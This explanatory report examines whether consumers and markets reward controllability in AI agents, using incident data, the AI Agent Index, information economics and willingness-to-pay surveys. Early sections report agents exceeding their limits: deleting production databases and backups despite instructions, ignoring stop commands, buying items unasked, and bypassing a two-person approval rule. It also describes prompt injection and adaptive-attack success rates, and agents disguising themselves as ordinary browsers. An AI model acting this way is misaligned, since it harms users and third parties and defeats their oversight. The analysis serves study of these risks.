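# Whether markets reward or penalize controllability in consumer AI agents

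## What controllability is and why a market might fail to reward it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that, unlike a chatbot, carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems. It can send messages, run programs, fill in forms and make payments. Controllability is how well a user can limit, watch, stop, correct and undo what the agent does. Agents on sale differ in controllability. Providing more of it takes engineering time, slows tasks and may lose customers to a rival whose product interrupts less. Whether the market rewards makers for providing it depends on whether buyers can see the difference, whether they want it at the price, and who is harmed when it is missing.

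The buyers are ordinary shoppers by now. Ahead of Black Friday 2026, 59 percent of US shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's holiday shopping, a National Retail Federation figure that Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reported. (The figure covers AI in general, not only agents that pay.)

One such shopper is choosing between two agents sold by monthly subscription. Both find products, compare prices and check out with a stored card. The controllable one shows her the basket and waits for her approval before each payment, keeps a log of the pages it visited and its purchases, and has a stop button. The basic one takes her request and returns an order number. She can see the stop button on the sign-up page, but she can't tell whether it works while a payment is going through, whether the log is complete, or what either agent would do on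 a web page written to deceive it.

### The parts of controllability

Much of the evidence on how control fails comes from incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents from the decade to 2026 and sorts them by what broke down between the system and the people around it. The counts reflect what the press noticed, so they are not failure rates, but the cases are good enough to help break controllability into its components.

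Limits on access determine which accounts and files the agent can reach and how much money it can spend. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the action space and distinguishes it from autonomy, which concerns how often the agent pauses for approval. For the shopper, a prepaid card with 50 dollars on it is a limit. An instruction to spend no more than 50 dollars is much weaker, because the agent weighs it against everything else it reads. Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database even though the founder had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. Limits can also be looser than people realize. An agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a firm's database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing web domains.

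Approval means the agent asks before it acts. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent configured only to report would have answered the same request with a list.

Monitoring includes a live view of what the agent is doing and a log of what it has done. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing. The user learned of the problem when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

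Controllability also includes being able to stop an agent. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses a wider term, steerability, for an agent's ability to "expose and respond to human control signals throughout task execution", and finds that current coding agents leave people to choose between full autonomy and constant supervision. A stop command is the most basic control signal, but it can still fail. A director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, an agent with broad access to its user's accounts, start to empty her Gmail inbox. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, OpenClaw had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

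Undo is the hardest part of controllability for sellers to add afterwards, because it depends on what the action left intact. Offering it therefore commits the seller to limiting which actions the agent takes in the first place. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In shopping, a buyer can cancel an order before dispatch but can't get a refund on a non-refundable ticket once it is paid for.

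The last part is resistance to prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page, file or message to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A product review might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to choose a more expensive model, or to send the buyer's address to a third party. No one has a complete defense. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) quotes a statement from an announcement about OpenAI's Atlas browser that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

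A seller can include or omit these parts without changing the model, except for resistance to injection, which depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends largely on how the agent is deployed. Controllability is therefore a product decision that sales and prices can influence.

### Visible control, effective control and levels of autonomy

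A visible control is one the buyer can see, such as an approval prompt or a stop button. An effective control prevents or reverses unwanted actions. Controls often have only one of these properties. The stop command that failed to save the Gmail inbox was visible but ineffective. Approval steps can fail in several ways: the agent skips the step, the step is missing for the one operation that matters, or the user clicks yes without reading. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Backups, filters for injected text and narrow access rights are effective, but buyers don't see them working. A seller who competes on what buyers notice therefore has a reason to spend on prompts and buttons first, though it's not obvious that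 these do the most for safety.

A common shorthand for all this is the autonomy level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user:

- L1, operator. The user directs the work and the agent acts on command.
- L2, collaborator. Both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
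- L3, consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- L4, approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- L5, observer. The user can read the logs and has an emergency off-switch, nothing else.

The shopper's controllable agent sits at about L4 and the basic one close to L5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for firms that sort their own agents by risk, adopts this scale and traces it to a ten-level scale for undersea robots and to the levels of driving automation. The role names on this scale describe the user, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also presents a rival scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and the "collaborator" at level 3.

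An autonomy level describes how an agent is designed and doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Feng and colleagues classed Operator as L2, and it still bought the eggs. All twelve failure types that Wang and colleagues distinguish occurred at both low and high autonomy, though they took different forms. Of the 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy.

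### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. The car runs again, but the owner still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

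A single agent has attributes of each kind. Before purchase, a buyer can, with some effort, check which permissions the agent requests and whether it has an approval setting, a log, a stop button and a spending cap. These checks cover only visible control. By using the agent, the buyer learns how often the prompts interrupt, whether the log is legible and, if something goes wrong, whether the stop button works and the refund arrives.

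Serious failures are rare for any one person, so users learn slowly from experience. Suppose a careless agent does something badly wrong in one month out of 100 and a careful agent in one month out of 500. After a year, 89 percent of the careless agent's users have seen nothing go wrong, compared with 98 percent of the careful agent's. Almost all users are satisfied, so hardly any have learned which kind of agent they have. For most users, effective control therefore becomes less like an experience attribute, which buyers can judge through use, and more like a credence attribute, which they can't judge even after use.

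Resistance to prompt injection is a credence attribute. A user whose agent is never attacked learns nothing about it, and a successful attack may leave no trace that the user would recognize. Testers can misjudge it too. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes an experiment on seven agents and 1,024 browsing tasks. Fixed attack texts succeeded on between 0.5 and 4 percent of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31 percent against the agent running Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five. GPT-5.5 had done better than Sonnet 5 on the fixed texts (0.5 percent against 2), so a buyer choosing between the two on that score would have picked the one more vulnerable to the adaptive attacker.

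Whose interests an agent serves is a related quality that is just as hard to observe. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, imagines a person whose agent compares insurance policies, negotiates and buys one at a pleasing price. The customer cannot tell whether that was the best offer or whether the agent favors sponsored products. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers who may shape an agent without the user's knowledge. An approval prompt helps little because the user approves the purchase without seeing the options that the agent left out.

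### Lemons, unraveling and shrouding

Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. In the classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to describe a process called adverse selection. He argued that if buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, both must sell at the same price, and the owner of a good car would rather keep it than sell at that price. As good cars leave the market, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the next-best cars leave as well.

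In Akerlof's model, the market can collapse completely. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners with x below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than p. The same problem arises at every price, so nobody trades, even though every trade would have made both sides better off. Real markets rarely collapse like this, but Akerlof's remark about incentives is relevant to AI agents. When buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on AI systems in the laboratory.

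Good sellers who lose by being mistaken for bad ones have a reason to disclose their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences in 1981. The best seller discloses to escape the average price. This lowers the average quality of those who stay silent, so the next-best seller now gains by disclosing, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Buyers then treat silence as an admission of low quality. This process is called unraveling, and if it worked for AI agents, no one would need to make sellers publish anything.

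Unraveling, in which sellers disclose their quality because buyers assume the worst of silence, requires several conditions. Disclosure has to be free, buyers have to be able to verify it, they have to notice who is silent and draw the right conclusion, and sellers have to know their own quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, lists the question of why unraveling fails to happen first among its theoretical issues. According to Erlei and colleagues, sellers in practice disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and add complexity. Nearly all the conditions for unraveling look hard to meet for AI agents. A seller who has tested only with fixed attack texts may not know how well its agent resists a determined attacker. When some sellers don't know their own quality, silence is no longer strong evidence of a bad product, and a seller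 with something to hide can pass for one that never checked.

Shrouding, which Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson described in 2006, is a further reason, and it can survive competition. For example, a firm may sell a cheap printer and make its money on ink. Buyers who overlook the price of ink pay too much, while those who understand the scheme buy the cheap printer and economize on ink. A rival has little reason to expose the scheme, because many of the buyers it educated would stay with the cheap printer and start to economize too. An agent that costs little because its maker earns commissions on what it buys would fit the pattern. A competitor who explained this to the public might mainly teach people to use the cheap agent and double-check its choices.

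### One example in three versions

This leaves open how much buyers would pay for control if they could see it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect consumers to want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents" and to look hard for reliable information about them. But they consider it unclear how that demand translates into willingness to pay, the most a buyer would spend. Some invented numbers help distinguish the possibilities.

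Suppose the controllable agent costs its seller 12 dollars a month per customer and is worth 15 to a buyer who understands what it is, while the basic agent costs 8 and is worth 9. The surplus, worth minus cost, is 3 dollars for the controllable agent and 1 for the basic one. If buyers are informed, the controllable agent wins, because its seller can charge up to 14 dollars, earning a profit of up to 2 dollars a month, and still leave the customer as well off as a rival who sells the basic agent at cost.

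If buyers can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, they will pay no more for either than the average value of the agents on sale. When a share s of those agents is controllable, that average is 15s + 9(1 − s), or 9 + 6s. The seller of a controllable agent breaks even only if 9 + 6s is at least 12, so s must be at least 0.5. At a share of 0.4, the price is $11.40, and sellers lose 60 cents a month per customer on controllable agents but make $3.40 on basic ones. Sellers then withdraw the controllable agents, the price falls to $9, and $2 of surplus per customer per month is lost.

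Even a share of controllable agents above one half is unstable. When both kinds of agent sell at the same price, the basic one earns 4 dollars more, so each maker of controllable agents gains by quietly dropping the controls, and one maker doing so barely changes the average. Third-party certification of quality would fix this if buyers believed it and it added less than 2 dollars a month to the cost.

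In another version, buyers see everything, but the controllable agent interrupts them with prompts and takes longer to run errands. This friction lowers its worth from 15 to 12.50. Its surplus is now 0.50, against 1 for the basic agent, so informed buyers rightly choose the basic one. A label would not change their choice, and a ban on basic agents would cost each customer 50 cents a month. Reducing the friction from 2.50 to less than 2 would raise the controllable agent's worth above 13, and buyers would then prefer it. The 12.50 figure is uncertain, though, because buyers may underrate rare disasters, especially after a year of use without one. If they do, part of their indifference to control is an information problem.

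In the final case, the friction remains and the basic agent also does 2 dollars of harm a month to people who have no part in the purchase. For example, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not put that person back, and the Kiro outage cut off customers who had never dealt with Kiro. Shahidi and colleagues add a milder case, in which agents make job applications so easy that employers are overwhelmed by them. Counting the harm, the basic agent is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to society and the controllable one 0.50. Buyers still choose the basic agent because they bear none of the 2 dollars. An accurate label would not change their choice unless they valued harm to strangers at more than a quarter of its dollar amount.

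| Version | Surplus, controllable | Surplus, basic | Harm to outsiders from basic | Informed buyers choose | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | 3 | 1 | 0 | Controllable | Controllable |
| Friction | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | Basic | Basic |
| Friction and harm to outsiders | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | Basic | Controllable |

Each of these failures calls for a different remedy, and a remedy applied to the wrong one is useless or harmful. When quality is hidden, buyers need information they can trust. When the problem is friction, the remedy is better design or leaving the market alone. When products harm outsiders, the remedy is liability or a minimum standard, which bars products below a set level from sale.

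The three failures should also produce different evidence in a real market. If the problem is hidden quality, sales or prices should change once a credible label appears. If the problem is friction, people who fully understand the control will decline to pay for it or will switch it off. If the problem is harm to outsiders, users will be satisfied while third parties are injured. Each of the cases that follow can be checked for these signs, whether the product is an AI agent, a phone app or a refrigerator.

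## What sellers of 30 AI agents disclose about control

A market can reward controllability only if buyers can tell which agents have more of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to work this out from public sources. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that are prominent, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Twelve are chat applications that can also take actions, 5 are browser agents, which click and type on web pages, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for office work. Only the first two groups, 17 of the 30, are products a consumer might consider.

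Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from websites, documentation, demos and published papers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries before publication. Only 23 percent of the developers replied, with substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but they ran no experiments to test how the agents behave. A stop command like the one that failed to save the Gmail inbox would still count as a documented stop. A blank means only that the researchers found no public information, so a seller may have the feature and never mention it. This matters less for the question of what buyers can see, because shoppers have the same public information and much less time to search it.

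### Stop buttons, approvals and logs

Stop buttons are fairly common. Sellers of 20 of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop. Another 4 agents run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent and three business platforms, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. (The remaining six fall into neither count.)

Steering an agent during a task is harder. Staufer and colleagues report that 2 of the 5 browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, give the user no way to be involved once a task is under way. But according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the user can pause or stop Comet at any time, so Comet lacks only a way to redirect it or take over. The AI Agent Index website also lists Browser Use among the business platforms, so the share of 2 in 5 is doubtful.

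Agents mostly ask for approval before risky steps. Four browser agents ask before steps such as logging in or paying, and three coding agents ask before editing files or running commands. On HubSpot Breeze, approval is the default when a customer sets up an action, but agents that start automatically in the background can run without it. Five of the 30 agents have a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live.

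The AI Agent Index reports no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit, for 12 of the 30 agents. This field mainly covers usage statistics, so those agents may still offer other ways to monitor or control them. Ordinary ChatGPT has only the limit notice in this field, but its entry also mentions a visible summary of its reasoning and a way to stop it at any time. Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions and 6 show only summarized reasoning, which are better figures for the live view and log that a shopper would care about.

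### The empty safety fields

Sellers disclose much less about how safe their agents are than about what the agents do. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (confining the agent so that it can't reach other systems), the risks the developer evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 percent, are empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries, or about 8 percent.

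Sellers disclose test results least often. Sellers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) have their own system card, which is a developer's report on a product's risks and tests. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions create risks that the model alone does not have.

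Browser agents, the most autonomous of the consumer products, have information in an average of 3.2 of the eight safety fields, against 4.5 for chat agents. Business platforms have the least, at 2.7, even though many of their customers have purchasing departments. Those customers do get a different kind of assurance from general standards such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company handles data. The researchers found that 25 of the 30 agents comply with at least one such standard. Sellers probably supply the certificates that corporate buyers already ask for, and few buyers yet ask how an agent responds to a hostile web page.

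### Comet and ChatGPT Agent

At the end of 2025, a shopper with a stored card might well have compared Comet and ChatGPT Agent. Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet in July 2025 as a browser with a built-in agent, and advertised it for errands from grocery orders to holiday planning. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent the same month. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT Agent combines a research tool with Operator, the agent that bought the eggs. The comparison below draws on Staufer and colleagues, the Comet entry and the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

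| | Comet | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | L4 to L5 | L2 to L4 |
| Approval before a purchase | None found | Yes, at checkout |
| Taking over during a task | Hardly possible | Possible, and the user can hand control back |
| Pause or stop | At any time | At any time |
| Record of actions | Visible trace | Visible trace |
| Safety results for the agent itself | None found | System card |
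| Identification to websites | Reportedly the same as Chrome's | Signature on every request |

On this evidence, ChatGPT Agent is the better choice for anyone who wants control, but the Comet column seems to have been out of date in the row that matters most to a shopper. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, which ICAI, an Indian accountants' institute, had online by November 2025, reports that an update required explicit permission before Comet could log in or complete a purchase. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* also mentions a permission request, in an update that lets Comet work on longer and more complex jobs. Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users' hands* reports that Perplexity has since added switches for the agent's permissions to the browser's homepage.

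The researchers wrote in the Comet entry that they had never seen Comet ask for approval. They may have tried it before the update, or the prompt may appear less often than the announcements suggest. Either way, their entry left out a visible control that the press had already covered, even though they were specialists and had invited the seller to correct them. Ordinary buyers are unlikely to be better informed, even about approval prompts, which are supposed to be easy to notice.

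Customers may not have caused the change in Comet. Security researchers had published several prompt injection flaws in it during 2025, including one that let text on a web page act as commands. The ICAI article presents the new prompts as a response to security concerns.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page described controls over how long OpenAI keeps a user's data and whether it trains models on that data. These controls apply more to what OpenAI does than to what the agent does.

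ChatGPT Agent is also slow, which buyers notice at once. Users of Operator had complained that it was slow and sometimes kept asking them for help with tasks it should have managed alone, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*. OpenAI's research lead said one cupcake order took ChatGPT Agent almost an hour. Not all of that delay comes from safety features.

### Whether buyers read silence as bad news

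The theory of unraveling predicts that all but the worst sellers will disclose. The top of the ranking fits this prediction. Claude Code has information in all eight safety fields, and the large AI companies report the most overall. In the browsing experiment described earlier, the agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also resisted a persistent attacker better than the other five. At the bottom of the ranking, Manus and Moonshot AI each have information in one field.

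Disclosure has not spread as widely as it should have. The average agent has information in only 3.5 of the eight fields. A perfect score doesn't prove quality either, because one of the fields is for known incidents. Claude Code has information in all eight fields partly because of a reported security concern.

Unraveling continues only if buyers notice a blank and think worse of the product. No study seems to have tested whether buyers of agents do this, but the correction round offers a hint about what sellers expect. Every seller could have filled its blanks before publication with little effort, and a seller afraid of what customers would conclude had good reason to do so. Most did not even reply. Some may have had nothing to add. Others may have assumed that few customers read academic indexes, which would itself be a reason for unraveling to stall. Manus and Moonshot stayed silent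 and still met the Index's test of prominence, although any company valued at a billion dollars can pass that test.

Even a suspicious buyer would struggle to tell what a missing disclosure means. Most sellers build on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that another company trained, and some may never have measured how the finished agent behaves.

Independent testing would help buyers, but there appears to be no newer edition of the Index and no comparative test of agents by a consumer organization. Buyers can find material like Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's scorecard. It gives an overall score of 5.28, labeled "High", although the component scores for attack surface, blast radius and defenses are all labeled "Medium". Shoppers would probably find these ratings hard to use.

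### Agents that pass for ordinary visitors

One form of control, making an agent identifiable to websites, mainly benefits people other than the buyer. A browser sends each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. If the string names the agent, the site can limit it, block it or trace a problem back to it. Sellers of 7 of the 30 agents publish stable strings and internet addresses that a site can check. Another 6 agents use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary human traffic. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 that signs each request with a digital signature, which the site can check against a public key that OpenAI has published.

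A signature also has some value to the user, since it helps prove what the agent did. But a seller that identifies its agent risks having it blocked, because sites can turn away only the agents they recognize. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule blocking ChatGPT-User, the openly named agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Customers of a blocked agent see only that it can't shop on Amazon. If sites gave identified agents better access than anonymous ones, sellers would have a reason to identify their agents. Staufer and colleagues mention lists of approved agents as one possible way to do this.

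Perplexity's decision not to identify Comet's agent led to a lawsuit. The dispute began in November 2024, when Amazon objected to an earlier Perplexity feature that placed orders through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer.

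On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order and threw it out on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) placed the agent's missing identification at the core of the dispute but decided the appeal on a narrower point. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Perplexity's agent, Comet, runs on the user's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the agent as a tool. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

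Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing either.

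How much harm unidentified agents do is disputed, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer. The blog Educated Guesswork separates three complaints in Amazon's case: security flaws that endanger the user, the loss of personalized shopping, and Comet's presenting itself as Chrome. Only the last concerns identification. PPC Land notes that Comet's agent also skips the sponsored products that earn Amazon money, and Amazon has agents of its own. The appeals court found the evidence of harm to Amazon weak. Identification would also let Amazon shut out a competitor, and that gain shouldn't count as a public benefit.

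The turn to contract law may give buyers a reason to care how their agents present themselves, because they could lose their accounts. Amazon at first suspended the accounts of customers who used the agent, then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Muse's users now see a notice reminding them that they agreed to the conditions the agent is violating. Buyers might respond, though, by choosing a better-disguised agent.

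## What buyers say they want and would pay for

Better disclosure would help sellers of controllable agents only if buyers want control enough to pay for it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, using a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks, such as booking travel, scheduling appointments and getting support in emotional distress, across nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Most respondents thought they knew AI fairly well and 62 percent had a positive view of it, so they probably resemble the early customers for agents more than they resemble the general public.

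### Handing over the work and keeping the final say

The researchers asked people how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. People chose "a lot" or "the entire amount" in 41 percent of the ratings and "none" in 16 percent. They trusted an agent working alone less (3.02 on a five-point scale) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI together (3.43).

Many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work but leave the final say to them. One would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and consider it the main pattern in the written answers. But only 8.8 percent of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, which is vaguer, and 48 percent asked the AI to carry out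 the task. The 8.8 percent is probably an underestimate, because people may not mention a final say that they take for granted.

Direct questions about payments get stronger answers, but the answers depend on the wording. Ipsos surveyed 1,500 US adults in February 2026, and Practical Ecommerce reports that 27 percent of Gen Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4 percent of Gen X and younger Boomers. Six months later, the marketing agency Croud found that 69 percent of Americans would let AI buy something without approving that transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Both results can be right, because someone who would let an agent reorder dog food but not choose a laptop could say yes to Croud and no to Ipsos. Croud's respondents trusted AI most with routine purchases.

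In a survey that YouGov ran with Visa's Michael Nevski, 67 percent of the people likely to use a purchasing agent said they would use a safeguard that let a human review transactions above a certain size. This suggests that many buyers want an agent that asks about expensive or unusual purchases and handles the rest on its own.

### Who would pay, and how much

Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. Across all tasks, the median was $5 a month, or $10 as a single payment. In about 30 percent of the ratings, people said they would pay nothing.

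| Area | Automation wanted (0 to 4) | Median monthly payment | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $3 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $5 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $5 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $5 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $5 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $8.99 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $5 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $5 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $2 | $5 |

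The areas where people most wanted automation differed from those where they would pay the most for it. Travel ranked first for automation but next to last for monthly payment, while work ranked sixth for automation and first for payment. The amount of money people expected to save seems to better explain what they would pay. Among those who would pay something, each one-point increase in expected savings on a five-point scale was associated with a one-time payment about 17 percent larger.

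After adjustment for differences between areas, people who wanted more automation were more likely to be willing to pay something. One step up the automation scale multiplied the odds of being willing to make a one-time payment by 1.43, and a monthly payment by 1.35. For one-time payments, that would raise the share willing to pay from the average of 71 percent to about 78 percent. But among people willing to pay, wanting more automation did not predict how much they would pay.

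This gives sellers some reason to favor autonomy, since the customers who want the agent to do more are also the most likely to start paying. It is not, however, a reason to remove controls.

 

The survey measured how much of the work people would hand over, which is separate from who has the final say. For example, an agent that finds a flight, fills in the form and stops at the payment page has done nearly all the work but still leaves the decision to its user. The survey found no measurable link between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted automated.

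Autonomy and oversight conflict when an agent prompts the user so often that the user ends up doing the task alongside it. Removing prompts is a cheaper way to make an agent look more automatic than making it more competent, and a seller who watches only sign-ups might not see the difference. The link between wanting automation and being willing to pay is also only a correlation. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both want more automation and be readier to pay, in which case building a more autonomous agent would not make more people willing to pay.

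### Control against results

In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent, whereas Wheeler's respondents had to imagine one. The agent wrote messages for each person in a group chat with two colleagues or two relatives, all simulated by software. Beforehand, participants gave the researchers three true facts about themselves that the others in the chat should not learn.

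The experiment crossed three kinds of personalization with three levels of autonomy. One version of the agent had access to the secrets, a second had access only to harmless facts about the user, and a third had no personal information. At the lowest level, the user approved or edited every message. At the middle level, the agent sent messages by itself but needed the user's approval for any that a filter flagged as sensitive. At full autonomy, the user could only watch.

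When the agent had access to the secrets, the middle level did best. Its users trusted the agent about half a point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who approved every message, and their privacy concern was 0.8 points lower. They were also 0.67 points more willing to use it, but that difference could be due to chance, even though Zhang and colleagues count their hypothesis about it as supported. When the agent had only harmless facts, the estimated advantages disappeared. People seem to value an approval step mainly when the agent might otherwise reveal something embarrassing.

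People who could only watch a fully autonomous agent trusted it about as much, and were about as willing to use it, as people who approved everything it did. But with 50 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

Approving every message also gave people only limited protection. The agent with access to the secrets included at least one of them in its messages for every user, but 37 percent of these users did not notice. Of the 50 people in this group who approved each message, 19 noticed nothing sensitive. The other 31 did, and 30 of them removed at least one item.

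Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, set control directly against results. In three experiments, people chose between a human expert and an algorithm to make a decision for them. Each option either left the final say to the participant or acted alone, and each promised a high or a low benefit. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.)

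The first experiment asked people to imagine investing a tenth of their income. Without control, the money would leave their bank account automatically. Offering control moved preferences toward an option by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, while promising a 21 percent return instead of 3 percent moved them by more than 2 points. In the second experiment, participants had a real £1 to invest, and control had no measurable effect. In the third, which was about choosing a romantic date, control moved preferences by 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 or 1.3 points from raising match accuracy from 75 to 95 percent.

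The investment experiments make a preference for control hard to detect, because a sevenfold difference in returns would outweigh most other considerations and few people worry about losing £1. The contrast with dating is still informative, since people readily gave up control when success was easy to define but kept it when the choice was personal. Shopping includes both kinds of decision. Reordering printer paper has a right answer, whereas choosing a birthday present is more like choosing a date, so demand for approval prompts could differ greatly between two purchases that cost the same.

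### The price of deciding for oneself

People may pay extra for control even when it does not lead to better outcomes. Economists call the extra amount a control premium. In *Taking a Load Off*, Korting (2019) measured it among 180 Cornell students in a task modeled on electricity contracts that let a utility switch off a customer's air conditioner when power is short.

The students searched for hidden words at $1 a word. They had 30 seconds per puzzle, or 60 if they paid for an upgrade. Korting then offered them a gamble. With probability 1 − p they could upgrade for $1.25, and with probability p they could not upgrade at all. Each student named the highest fixed fee for the upgrade that they would prefer to this gamble. A student who cared about neither risk nor control for its own sake would name

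fee = (1 − p) × 1.25 + p × W,

where W is the most that the upgrade is worth to that student. If W is $3 and p is 20 percent, the fee is $1.60. On average the students named fees 9 to 32 percent above the neutral level, which in this example means between $1.74 and $2.11. The premium grew roughly in proportion to the stakes and to the chance of losing control. Korting's preferred estimates allow for the tendency to overweight small probabilities, which makes the premium smaller than it would otherwise appear. Strict checks for attention and consistency removed another 137 students, so the result comes from an unusually careful group.

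People may pay a premium to choose on average even if some of them would rather not choose. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp looked for such people in an online experiment with 1,422 participants. The researchers first found two lotteries that each participant considered equally good, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting a stranger choose. Because the participant valued both lotteries equally, any payment had to be for the choosing itself.

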